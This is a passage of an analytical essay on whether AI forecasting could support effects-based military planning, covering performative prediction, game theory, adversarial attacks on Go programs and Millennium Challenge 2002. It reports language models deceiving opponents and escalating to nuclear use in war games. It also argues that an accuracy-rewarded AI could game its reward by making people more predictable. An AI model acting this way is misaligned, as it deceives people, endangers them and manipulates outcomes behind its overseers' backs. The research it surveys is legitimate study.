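Centaur's task was fairly easy in one respect, because it could see each person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Someone who has picked the left-hand machine nine times will probably pick it again. Critics have found that Centaur still predicts surprisingly well when they remove or change the instructions, which suggests that it relies partly on such patterns rather than on understanding the task. War planners rarely have this kind of data, because they seldom see a government make the same decision many times.

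### Language models in war games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model's message to its opponent could differ from its action, which could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed, and sometimes deceived them. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing badly. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it had a deadline.

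These results show that the models can reason about strategy, but they are poor evidence of how real leaders would behave. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several serious crises, and real governments sometimes back down. The players in these games had no cities to lose or colleagues to argue with. The effect of the deadline also shows that a designer's choice of rules can change the result.

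*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) tested how realistically language models simulate leaders. It presented a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to models playing the same roles. The models agreed with the experts on many decisions but differed significantly on others. Describing a simulated player as a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath had little effect on its choices.

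That is a serious fault in a tool for coercion, which depends on how one leader differs from another. Newer models are probably better at playing a character, but nobody can run the decisive test of putting the real leaders through the same crisis. Simulated games are more useful for finding possibilities that a staff has overlooked. The human players of the Sigma games did this well in 1964, when they showed that North Vietnam might simply keep fighting.

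### Forecasting the effect of an action

Most forecasting tests measure how well a forecaster predicts what will happen. An effects-based planner needs to know what would happen after a particular attack, and whether it would have happened without the attack. A forecaster can do very well on these tests and still be bad at predicting the effects of an attack.

Alexander distinguishes three kinds of forecast. A passive forecast gives the chance of an event, such as war between two countries this year. A conditional forecast gives the chance of that event if something else turns out to be true, such as one country evacuating its embassy in the other. That chance is high, because governments evacuate embassies when they expect a war. A causal forecast estimates how much the evacuation would change the chance of war, which may be very little. Lee and colleagues write the conditional forecast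 as P(*Y* | *X*) and the causal one as P(*Y* | do(*X*)), where "do" means that somebody makes *X* happen.

The same difference could badly mislead an attacker. Suppose 100 governments face a demand from a stronger power. Fifty are weak and each have a 60% chance of giving in, while the other 50 are strong and each have a 10% chance. Bombing doesn't change either chance. But attackers prefer weak targets, so they bomb 40 of the weak governments and 10 of the strong ones.

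Of the 50 governments they bomb, 25 give in (24 weak and one strong). Of the 50 they leave alone, 10 do. A model trained on this record would correctly forecast that a bombed government has a 50% chance of giving in, against 20% for the rest. It would score well in a forecasting tournament, but an air force that attributed the difference to bombing would be completely wrong.

The remedy is to compare like with like. If *z* is the strength of the government, then

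P(gives in | do(bomb)) = Σ P(gives in | bomb, *z*) × P(*z*)

In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 35%, the same as without bombing. Alexander reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggest building causal forecasts this way, by asking an AI for a conditional forecast for every combination of the relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for a machine. At least one company already tries something similar, though no study has shown how well it works. The method works only if the list of factors includes everything that matters, and attackers often decide when to act based on secret information that is never recorded.

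About a year before Alexander wrote, in November 2026, the institute found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts were working on a new test, and thought the newer systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

Causal forecasts are easier to check when they predict the results of an experiment, because researchers decide at random who gets a treatment and the difference between the groups shows its effect. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, and they did as well for studies not yet published when its training ended.

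This is the best evidence so far that a language model can predict how people react to something done to them. However, most treatments were mild, such as reading a short message, and the outcomes were mostly survey answers. GPT-4 also tended to overestimate effect sizes, and it did worse on a separate set of large studies, especially those that measured behaviour outside a survey.

Saved games allow much stronger interventions. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) saved 1,900 moments from 475 Freeciv worlds, changed something at many of them, such as a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour, and let the game run on. It then compared the result with the same game left unchanged. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to predict the difference.

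The researchers score the size of a predicted effect so that an exact prediction gets 1 and a prediction of no effect gets 0. If a change really adds 10 gold, a forecast of 8 scores 0.8 and a forecast of 25 scores −0.5. In the standard worlds, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, so they would have done better by predicting no effect. Most of them got the direction of the effect right more often than chance but exaggerated its size. They also changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo edit, chosen to have almost no effect, as after a real one. Models that made good ordinary forecasts were not reliably good at predicting the effects of changes.

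An effects-based planner using such a model would tend to believe that every strike mattered. The planner might know that cutting an army's fuel supply would weaken it, but expect the army to collapse within days.

Li and colleagues also found some support for the knowledge view. GPT-5.6 Sol scored +0.13 when they gave it tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. The manual drew on 447 other worlds, far more experience than anyone has of real wars. But they estimate that even a forecaster who knew the complete state of the game and all its rules, but not its future random events, would score only about 0.39, because much of what follows from a single change in this game is chance.

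Freeciv may be easier to predict than a country, because its rules are fixed and much simpler. Lee and colleagues ran two small pilots of the same kind, with mildly encouraging results, but warn that skill at the game may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. The game's computer players also never see forecasts about themselves, so they cannot change their behaviour in response.

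## Forecasts that change what they forecast

People, unlike the computer players in Freeciv, often hear forecasts about themselves and change their plans. Most are not trying to prove the forecaster wrong, as an enemy government might be. A driver who hears that the motorway will be jammed takes another road to avoid the delay. The outcome then depends partly on the forecast, so a modeller who ignores people's reactions to it can be wrong even with perfect data about everything else.

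### From bank runs to reflexivity

The American sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay. His best-known example is a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so if enough depositors believe the rumour and ask for their money, the bank cannot pay them and the rumour comes true.

Forecasts can also defeat themselves. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, imagined a forecast that share prices would rise for three days and then fall. If investors believed the forecast, they would sell on the third day, and prices would fall a day early. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek legend, a father abandons his baby because an oracle has said the boy will kill him, and the boy grows up and kills him without knowing who he is.

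The investor George Soros, an admirer of Popper, applied the idea to financial markets and called it reflexivity. Traders' beliefs move prices, and prices then change the facts that the beliefs are about. When banks regard land as safe collateral, they lend more against it. Buyers bid up the price of land, which makes the loans look safer still. When lending slows, the process reverses.

According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people's reactions to a published forecast could make it false.

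### A forecast that survives publication

Two papers answered this argument in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with markets, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with election polls. Both showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it, as long as the outcome has upper and lower limits and the reactions vary without sudden jumps.

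Let *R*(*P*) be the share of people who will do something if the forecaster publishes the forecast *P*. The forecast is correct if *R*(*P*) = *P*, in which case *P* is called a fixed point of *R*. The result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the result must therefore go from at or above the forecast to at or below it, and if *R* has no jumps, the two must be equal at some point. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to forecasts of many quantities at once.

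The 1954 result shows that reactions alone do not rule out a correct public forecast, but it doesn't show how to find one. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know *R*, which includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief gives a different fixed point. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, in a market economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

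Continuity is a reasonable assumption for a million households, since a slightly higher forecast will probably change only a few minds. It is less reasonable for a cabinet of fifteen, where one minister's vote can turn a refusal into an acceptance. Suppose a cabinet would accept peace terms only if everyone expected it to refuse, perhaps because it could then present acceptance as its own free choice. Whether a public forecast predicted acceptance or refusal, the cabinet would do the opposite. A forecaster could still be right by publishing odds, but only if the chance of acceptance changed continuously with those odds.

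### When repeated forecasting settles down

Suppose the authorities in two cities tell residents to evacuate and publish the share of households *p* that they expect to comply. In the first city, people tend to follow their neighbours, and a share 0.2 + 0.6*p* complies. In the second, people worry about jammed roads and stay at home if they expect many others to leave, so the share is 1.4 − 1.8*p*, kept between 0 and 1. A forecast of 50% is correct in both cities. The authorities don't know this, so they start with 55% and then publish each result as the next forecast.

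| Round | Forecast in the first city | Forecast in the second city |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 53% | 41% |
| 2 | 51.8% | 66.2% |
| 3 | 51.1% | 20.8% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 50.4% | 0% |
| 6 | 50.2% | 100% |

In the first city, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from 50% by 0.6, so the forecasts approach the fixed point. In the second, each round multiplies that distance by −1.8, so the forecasts overshoot by more each time until they swing between 0% and 100%. With straight-line reactions, repeated forecasts settle from any starting point only if the slope is between −1 and 1.

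The authorities in the second city could do better by studying how people reacted. When the forecast fell by 14 points, from 55% to 41%, compliance rose by 25.2 points, from 41% to 66.2%. Dividing the change in compliance by the change in the forecast gives a slope of −1.8, which lets them calculate the fixed point of 50% after only two rounds. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that this method works for a broad class of forecasting models, even when repeated forecasting would never settle. It can fail if people's reactions change between rounds. They probably would in a real evacuation, because families who were stuck in traffic during the first round will treat the second forecast differently.

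### The stable forecast and the best one

Computer scientists call predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative". The first example in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) is a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let *D*(*θ*) be the pattern of outcomes that follows when the forecaster uses model *θ*, and let *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) be the penalty for that model's error on outcome *z*. A model *θ*ₛ is stable if no other model would have done better on the outcomes that *θ*ₛ itself produced:

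E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*ₛ)] ≤ E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)] for every *θ*, with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₛ)

The best model is the one with the lowest average penalty when each model is judged on the outcomes that it would produce:

minimise E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

A version of the paper's coin example shows the difference. The probability that the coin comes up heads is 0.6 + 0.2*p*, where *p* is the published forecast. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then comes up heads 75% of the time. Its expected squared error is 0.1875. If the forecaster publishes 83% instead, the chance of heads rises to only about 77%, so the forecast is too high. But the expected squared error falls to 0.183, because the coin has become easier to predict.

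Forecasts that are right on average can still have much larger errors than other available forecasts. Perdomo describes an event that is always one percentage point more likely than a forecast of 50% or less, and one point less likely than any higher forecast, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more will be right on average, but will have a squared error of 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Forecasting 0% every time gives an error of only 0.01, because the event then happens just 1% of the time.

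An AI rewarded only for accuracy could therefore earn more reward by making people more predictable, without understanding them better. Its record would also mislead a military planner, because the planner's forecasts will be secret and so will not push events toward the predicted outcome.

### The cost of finding a stable forecast

Real reactions to forecasts often jump. Some schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, so students just below it can do better than students just above it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a simple case in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. Repeated forecasting then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no single forecast is stable.

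They also prove that a forecaster can always avoid this problem by choosing at random among several models. Many standard learning methods produce a suitable set of models, no matter how people react. This improves on the 1954 theorems, which required continuity and didn't explain how to find the forecast. But the result guarantees only that no single model would have done better on average over the same outcomes. A planner who needs to know what one cabinet will decide may get little more than the probability of each decision.

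Finding even one stable model can be extremely hard. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) studied reactions just too strong for repeated forecasting to settle reliably. They proved that finding a stable model is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. This would limit a superhuman modeller too, but the proof concerns the worst cases of models with many interacting parts, and real societies may be much easier. For a single number, such as the share of households that will leave a city, the search is easy once the forecaster knows *R*.

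For an attacker, the number of trials is probably a more serious limit than computing power. The forecaster can learn how people will react only by using a model and watching. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) finds that the number of trials needed for a stable mixture grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable quantities in the model, and only slowly with the precision required. For very precise forecasts, this is close to the fewest possible in the worst case. A model with 20 adjustable quantities might then need dozens of trials. The paper mentions that a large social media company might manage a few dozen a year, but an attacker can't repeat the same war that many times.

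Three other papers from 2026 deal with complications that a war would bring:

- **Outside events.** Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let the population also change for reasons unconnected with the forecast. Repeated forecasting can keep up with slow changes but not with rapid, unpredictable ones.
- **Several forecasters.** Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, study forecasters who influence each other. Suppose each point by which one government revises its forecast moves a second government's forecast by 0.5 points, and each point the second moves shifts the first by 1.5. A change shrinks to 0.75 of its size on each round trip, so the forecasts settle. If 0.5 rises to 0.8, the change grows by a fifth each time, and the guarantee disappears.
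- **Misleading samples.** Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, show that in the worst case the people a forecaster studies behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. An attacker who tested a message on exiles could make this mistake.

### The Lucas critique

Economists met a related problem when governments tried to use patterns in past data. In the 1950s and 1960s, years of higher inflation had often been years of lower unemployment, so it seemed a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But workers and firms came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices. By the mid-1970s many countries had both high inflation and high unemployment, though oil prices were part of the cause.

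In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas concluded that relationships in past data depend partly on what people expected the government to do. When the government changes its policy, people change their expectations, and the old relationships may no longer hold. This is now called the Lucas critique.

This problem can arise even when analysts have not mistaken correlation for cause. Suppose that blacking out a capital made governments give in because an invasion had followed the blackout in every past war. An air force then starts using blackouts instead of invading. After one or two campaigns, other governments learn that a blackout no longer means troops are coming, and they hold out. The analysts had measured the effect correctly, but it depended on governments expecting an invasion, and the new policy ended that expectation.

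Lucas wanted economists to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's aims and the limits on what they can do, and to work out their behaviour from that. A superhuman modeller might do this much better than human analysts, and might realise, for instance, that the earlier governments feared the invasion more than the power cuts. Economists still disagree about how much the critique matters in practice, since small policy changes often leave old relationships roughly intact, but an all-out attack on a country's government is a large change.

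### A secret forecast and a visible attack

An attacker can avoid some of these problems by keeping its forecast secret, so that the enemy population cannot react to the forecast itself. But the population still reacts to the actions the attacker bases on it.

Suppose an attacker expects a share *q* of enemy garrisons to surrender. The more surrenders it expects, the fewer troops it thinks it needs, so it sends a share 1 − *q* of its force. But garrisons are more likely to surrender to a large force. Suppose the share that surrenders is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the share of the force sent. If the attacker expects 80% of garrisons to surrender, it sends a fifth of its force, and only 36% of them surrender. Only a forecast of about 56% would come true. Russia seems to have made a similar mistake at Kyiv in February 2022, when it sent a force better suited to facing a government that would quickly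 collapse.

In this case the attacker can easily avoid the problem by working out how many garrisons would surrender to each size of force, and then choosing the size. It needs only a good causal forecast for each possible attack, not a forecast that stays accurate after publication.

Such forecasts are still hard because people also react to what they expect others to do, as deserting soldiers do. An attack changes these expectations even if nobody knows what the attacker predicted, and people may infer the attacker's intentions from its targets or the size of its force. To predict the result, a modeller would need to know how many people would act at each level of expected support, how much support they expect now, and how the attack would change both. Most countries have no data on how many people would act at each level of expected support for anything as drastic as mutiny or revolt.

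An attacker that tries to shape expectations openly, for instance by broadcasting that most of the army has already deserted, has to be believed. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. With enough hermits, as in a traffic jam, people correct their behaviour after each mistake, which tends to bring the group back to one outcome. A correct public forecast is then possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. When nearly everyone is a tracker, as in a bank run, a trusted forecaster can make a forecast come true by publishing it, but people rarely trust an attacker that is bombing them.

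### Several fixed points and hidden beliefs

When people act on their expectations of what others will do, more than one forecast can be self-fulfilling. A bank survives if its depositors expect it to survive and fails if they expect it to fail. A modeller could know everything about the bank's finances and still not know which will happen. Salganik's music experiment had a similar result: the same songs succeeded in one group of participants and failed in another.

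*Predictive Analysis for Social Processes II* (2009), which uses protest as one of its examples, offers a sensible first test. Before making a forecast, analysts work out which outcomes a society could reach from its possible starting states. If starting states they cannot tell apart could lead to either calm or revolt, they should not expect to predict which will follow. They can then look for the measurements that would best separate the two outcomes.

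The economist Timur Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise people. Under a repressive government, many people hide what they think, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must be protesting before they join. People can see who is protesting, but not each other's thresholds.

In Kuran's best-known example, ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests alone. That makes 10%, which is not enough for anyone else to join, so the society looks calm. Then a bad experience with an official lowers the second person's threshold from 20% to 10%. The second person joins, which makes 20% and brings in the third. That makes 30%, which brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

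In a second society, the third person's threshold is 30% instead of 20%. After the same bad experience, the protest grows to two people and stops. A modeller who got one person's threshold wrong by ten points could predict a minor protest when a revolution was coming. In a country of millions, one person seldom matters this much, but a price rise or a massacre can lower many thresholds at once, and even a small shift may be enough to start a revolution.

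Kuran argued that the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions and the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar fell within two months. In a survey taken some months after the Berlin Wall opened in 1989, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them, and only 5% said they had expected it.

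These cases are good evidence that hidden beliefs matter, but they are a selected group, because people remember the revolutions that surprised them better than the ones analysts expected that never happened. They also partly support the knowledge view, because the thresholds existed and nobody had measured them. An AI that could read private messages might find much more discontent than any public opinion poll. But people who fear surveillance are careful in private messages too, and many probably don't know what they would do until they see a crowd in the street.

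A superhuman modeller could probably identify fragile governments better than it could predict when they will fall. Forecasts improve once a protest starts to spread, as they do once a Twitter post starts to spread, but an attacker who hopes that bombing will start a revolt needs the forecast before then. The attacker also has to know how the bombing will change people's thresholds for joining a protest. It may lower them by making the government look weak, or raise them by making protesters look like traitors.

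## Opponents who adapt and hide their choices

An enemy government strongly wants a forecast to be wrong if the attacker's plan depends on it, whereas most depositors in a bank run don't care whether a forecaster is right. The government gains by finding out what the attacker is counting on and doing something else, and it can also hide its choices or plant false information.

### The predictor and the avoider

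In the 1960s philosophers argued about whether somebody determined to be unpredictable could always succeed. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that they could if they knew what data the predictor had, reasoned just as well, and had time to repeat the predictor's calculation. If the data implied that the person would turn left, they would work this out and turn right, so the data couldn't support a correct prediction. Keeping the prediction secret wouldn't help, because the person could reconstruct it, and nor would better data if the person had them too.

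One condition that matters a good deal in war is that the avoider must value surprise more than the difference between its options. This is often true when it chooses where to hide a missile launcher, since one wood is about as good as another, but seldom when it decides whether to surrender. A cabinet that would much rather fight on won't give in just because the attacker expects it to fight on. A stubborn government that always does the opposite of what the attacker wants is also easy to predict.

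In 1966 Lewis and Richardson replied, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, that the argument tacitly assumed both sides could finish their calculations. The predictor has to follow the avoider's reasoning, which includes an attempt to follow the predictor's. Suppose, to simplify, that the avoider can carry out a million steps before it must choose, and that the predictor needs slightly more than a million to follow them. To copy that prediction, the avoider would also need more than a million steps, which it doesn't have. Giving the avoider more steps would only increase the number the predictor needs. Either side can finish if it has enough of an advantage over the other, but Scriven gave no reason to think that both can finish against each other.

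If only the predictor finishes its calculation, it succeeds, and a superhuman modeller would normally beat a human cabinet this way. However, Lewis and Richardson assume the predictor knows the avoider perfectly, which no attacker does. The avoider also has easier ways to escape than out-calculating the predictor. A spy might steal the prediction, or the avoider might guess it from where the attacker sends its forces.

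The avoider can also toss a coin to decide. Both papers accept that this makes a person as unpredictable as the coin, and Scriven suggests using a device based on quantum physics if a coin seems too predictable.

Scriven also warns that each time predictors act on a good prediction, the other side may notice and change its behaviour. A predictor with a secret source should therefore save it until the gain is very large. This makes an effects-based plan harder to carry out, because it needs several good predictions in a row.

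### Two sites and one battery

Game theory gives the value of the coin exactly. Suppose an attacker can strike one of two sites, worth 3 and 1, and the defender has a single air defence battery that fully protects whichever site it guards. The attacker gains the following:

| | Battery at the first site | Battery at the second site |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the first site | 0 | 3 |
| Strike the second site | 1 | 0 |

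The defender can use a mixed strategy, choosing which site to guard at random with fixed probabilities. If it guards the first site 75% of the time, a strike there succeeds 25% of the time and gains an average of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. A strike on the second site succeeds 75% of the time and gains an average of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Any strategy the attacker uses is a mix of these two strikes, so it also averages 0.75. Even a superintelligence that knew the defender's probabilities exactly would do no better on average than someone who picked a site at random.

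The defender can't lower the figure any further, because the attacker can randomize too. An attacker that strikes the first site 25% of the time averages 0.75 wherever the battery is.

Modelling pays only when the defender strays from these odds or chooses in a way that the attacker can foresee:

| How the defender places the battery | Best average gain for the attacker |
|---|---|
| First site 75% of the time, at random | 0.75 |
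| First site 75% of the time, but never away from it twice running | 1 |
| Always at the first site | 1 |
| Each site half the time, at random | 1.5 |
| First site 75% of the time, but the attacker foresees every move | 1.5 |

A defender who never leaves the first site open two days in a row has the right odds overall but is still partly predictable. After a day at the second site, the battery always returns to the first, so the attacker can strike the second site and gain 1 for certain. After a day at the first site, there is a one-in-three chance that the battery has moved, so a strike on the first site gains 1 on average. An attacker who notices this pattern gains a third more than if the defender chose independently each day with the same overall odds.

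The guarantee is an average over many strikes. On any one day there is still a 25% chance that the more valuable site is undefended, and an average is of little use to a government that may lose that site only once. The battery's position must also stay secret. An attacker that can see the battery from a satellite before each strike doesn't need to predict anything, and the defender's best reply is then to leave the battery at the first site and accept a loss of 1.

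A stronger attacker can also change the game by adding targets. If it buys missiles that reach a third site, also worth 3, the defender has to divide the battery's time between the two sites worth 3, and the attacker's guaranteed average doubles to 1.5. Scriven gives a similar Cold War example. If the Soviet Union might bomb either of two American cities, and the United States concentrates its defences on one of them, it has a 37.5% chance of stopping the attack. If the Soviet Union might bomb any of five cities, the chance falls to 15%. In both cases the attacker gains more from extra options than it could from a better model of the defender.

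### How well people randomise

Without help, people are rather bad at choosing at random. In the early 1950s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a "mind-reading machine" to guess whether a player would choose left or right. It recorded whether the player repeated a choice or switched after winning and after losing. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. This simple rule beat most people. A similar machine by Shannon's colleague David Hagelbarger won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds.

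Later experiments found that people tend to switch too often, probably because a long run of the same choice doesn't look random to them. If somebody switches 60% of the time, a predictor who always bets on a switch will be right 60% of the time. Experience helps people choose more randomly, but not perfectly. The economists Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that top tennis players at Wimbledon divided their serves between left and right in about the right proportions, but still switched sides too often.

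Defenders can use a random device instead of relying on intuition. In the two-site game, a commander could toss two coins every morning and move the battery to the second site only if both landed heads. Sticking to the result is hard, because it would leave the more valuable site open on a quarter of all days, and after a successful strike there, the commander would have to explain this to an inquiry. If officers override the result when they feel nervous, their choices follow a pattern again.

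### Programs that are hard to exploit

Game-playing programs have beaten the best human players at several games of hidden information, mostly without studying their opponents' habits. In 2017 Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. It aimed for a strategy that no opponent could exploit, and won money from the professionals' mistakes. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Many professionals now train with programs that work in similar ways.

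Stratego took longer. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned by playing against itself at a cost of a few thousand dollars. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him.

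One of Ataraxos's networks does predict what the opponent's hidden pieces are, but it learned from the program's own games and contained nothing specific to Niemeijer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well AI can read an individual, though it shows that an AI can beat people decisively at hiding and guessing without reading them individually.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program that reached superhuman level on an ordinary computer at Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

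These programs could practise on an exact copy of the game, which no war planner can do. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to help with real decisions where somebody can build a fast and accurate simulator. The mathematical guarantee behind a mixed strategy holds for two players with exactly opposed interests. It generally fails when there are more players, such as the allies, neutrals and civilians in a war, or when both sides could gain from a deal.

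### Go programs with a blind spot

A program can be far better than any human and still have a weakness that a poor player can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of its games, though it did not play Go well. It let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. The same method worked on other Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer.

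KataGo's developer added positions from these games to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- **Studying the trick.** The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. After further training, which used only 8% as much computing power as the defence, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation.
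- **A long arms race.** The researchers put a Go program through nine rounds in which it learned to beat an adversary and the adversary then learned to beat it. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, still won 81% of games at one setting.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers built a strong Go program on another design, in case KataGo's design was to blame. It had the same weakness.

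The defences made the attacks harder. When it searched very deeply before each move, the newest version of KataGo in the study, from May 2024, lost 56% of its games to the best adversary. But nearly all the successful attacks were variations on surrounding a ring, which amateurs easily learn to prevent. KataGo hadn't learned the general idea from the many examples it was given.

The adversaries could practise as much as they liked against a fixed copy of the program and see how it would respond to any position. An enemy government couldn't normally do this with an attacker's planning system, but it might if it stole a copy or if the attacker used a commercial model that anyone could rent. An attacker that relies on AI predictions therefore has to protect the model as carefully as the plan.

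The Stratego results do not rule out such a weakness in Ataraxos. Niemeijer had 20 games to find one, while the adversaries that beat KataGo trained solely to beat it. Before anyone discovered its weakness, KataGo would probably also have won a 20-game match against a human champion.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known test of effects-based planning against a thinking opponent is Millennium Challenge 2002, the exercise that Joint Forces Command later cited as evidence for operational net assessment. It ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, cost $250 million and combined computer simulations with live troops. A Blue team of 350 played an American force in the year 2007. Van Riper played a rogue commander in a country like Iraq or Iran, leading a Red team of 90.

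Van Riper had reason to be wary. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reports that in an exercise the year before, the umpires told him Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The umpires had assumed that future American sensors would find them.

In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) explains how he avoided Blue's surveillance. Couriers carried his most sensitive messages. Control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights instead of radio. He gave subordinates broad aims and relied on people who had worked together for years, so they needed few orders that Blue could intercept. Blue expected Red to switch to mobile and satellite phones once Blue destroyed certain communications nodes, but Red did not.

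Blue should not have been surprised by this, because its own operational net assessment database described how Red communicated. An assessment dated 15 July had noted that Red's pilots seemed to be practising a coordinated missile attack on a valuable American ship. On 26 July Red rehearsed its attack with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue.

Blue had meanwhile issued an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper tried twice to open talks and failed, concluded that Blue would attack anyway, and struck first. His forces fired missiles from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The attack destroyed most of the fleet within about ten minutes.

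This is poor evidence that Blue lacked data, since it had much of what it needed. An AI that read every entry in the database might well have warned Blue about the couriers and the rehearsals. But the simulation also contributed to the fleet's losses. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, explained how in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a Pentagon briefing. Safety rules kept the live ships in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved the virtual ships to match. The Navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. The operators had also switched off some of the ships' automatic defences, which had been firing at simulated airliners.

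Van Riper's report includes a partial answer to the point about defences. A retired naval officer recalculated the damage without Red's air-launched missiles, which the simulation had not let Blue shoot down, and found that only one more ship would have survived. The recalculation doesn't address where the ships were.

### What the umpires did next

The umpires ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship. In Van Riper's account, they based this on how many ships Blue needed to continue. From 29 July the exercise director sent instructions to Red's chief of staff instead of to Van Riper. Red had to switch on air defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and could not fire at the transport aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. The umpires also refused Red's requests to use chemical weapons. Later they had Red's troops surrender on two of four disputed islands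 because Blue was too weak to take all four. Blue never found Red's commander, so the umpires supplied his location each day from 5 August until his scheduled death on the 9th.

They also made operational net assessment look better than it was. Blue's commander praised it for making a special forces raid possible, but according to Van Riper, the information came from the exercise staff, who later worked with Red to connect the raid to the database.

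Kernan had practical reasons for some of this. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, and thousands of real troops were waiting to use them. He denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. But in its 752-page final report, the command admitted that the umpires restricted Red's freedom until "the end state was scripted" (quoted by Zenko), and that this scripting ensured a Blue victory. It also acknowledged that changes to the rules may have given Blue an advantage, and that Red surprised Blue largely because Blue kept to familiar American tactics.

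The official report is much more favourable about the exercise as a whole. In its opening summary, US Joint Forces Command calls the exercise a "major milestone". Jones notes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that it rated the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

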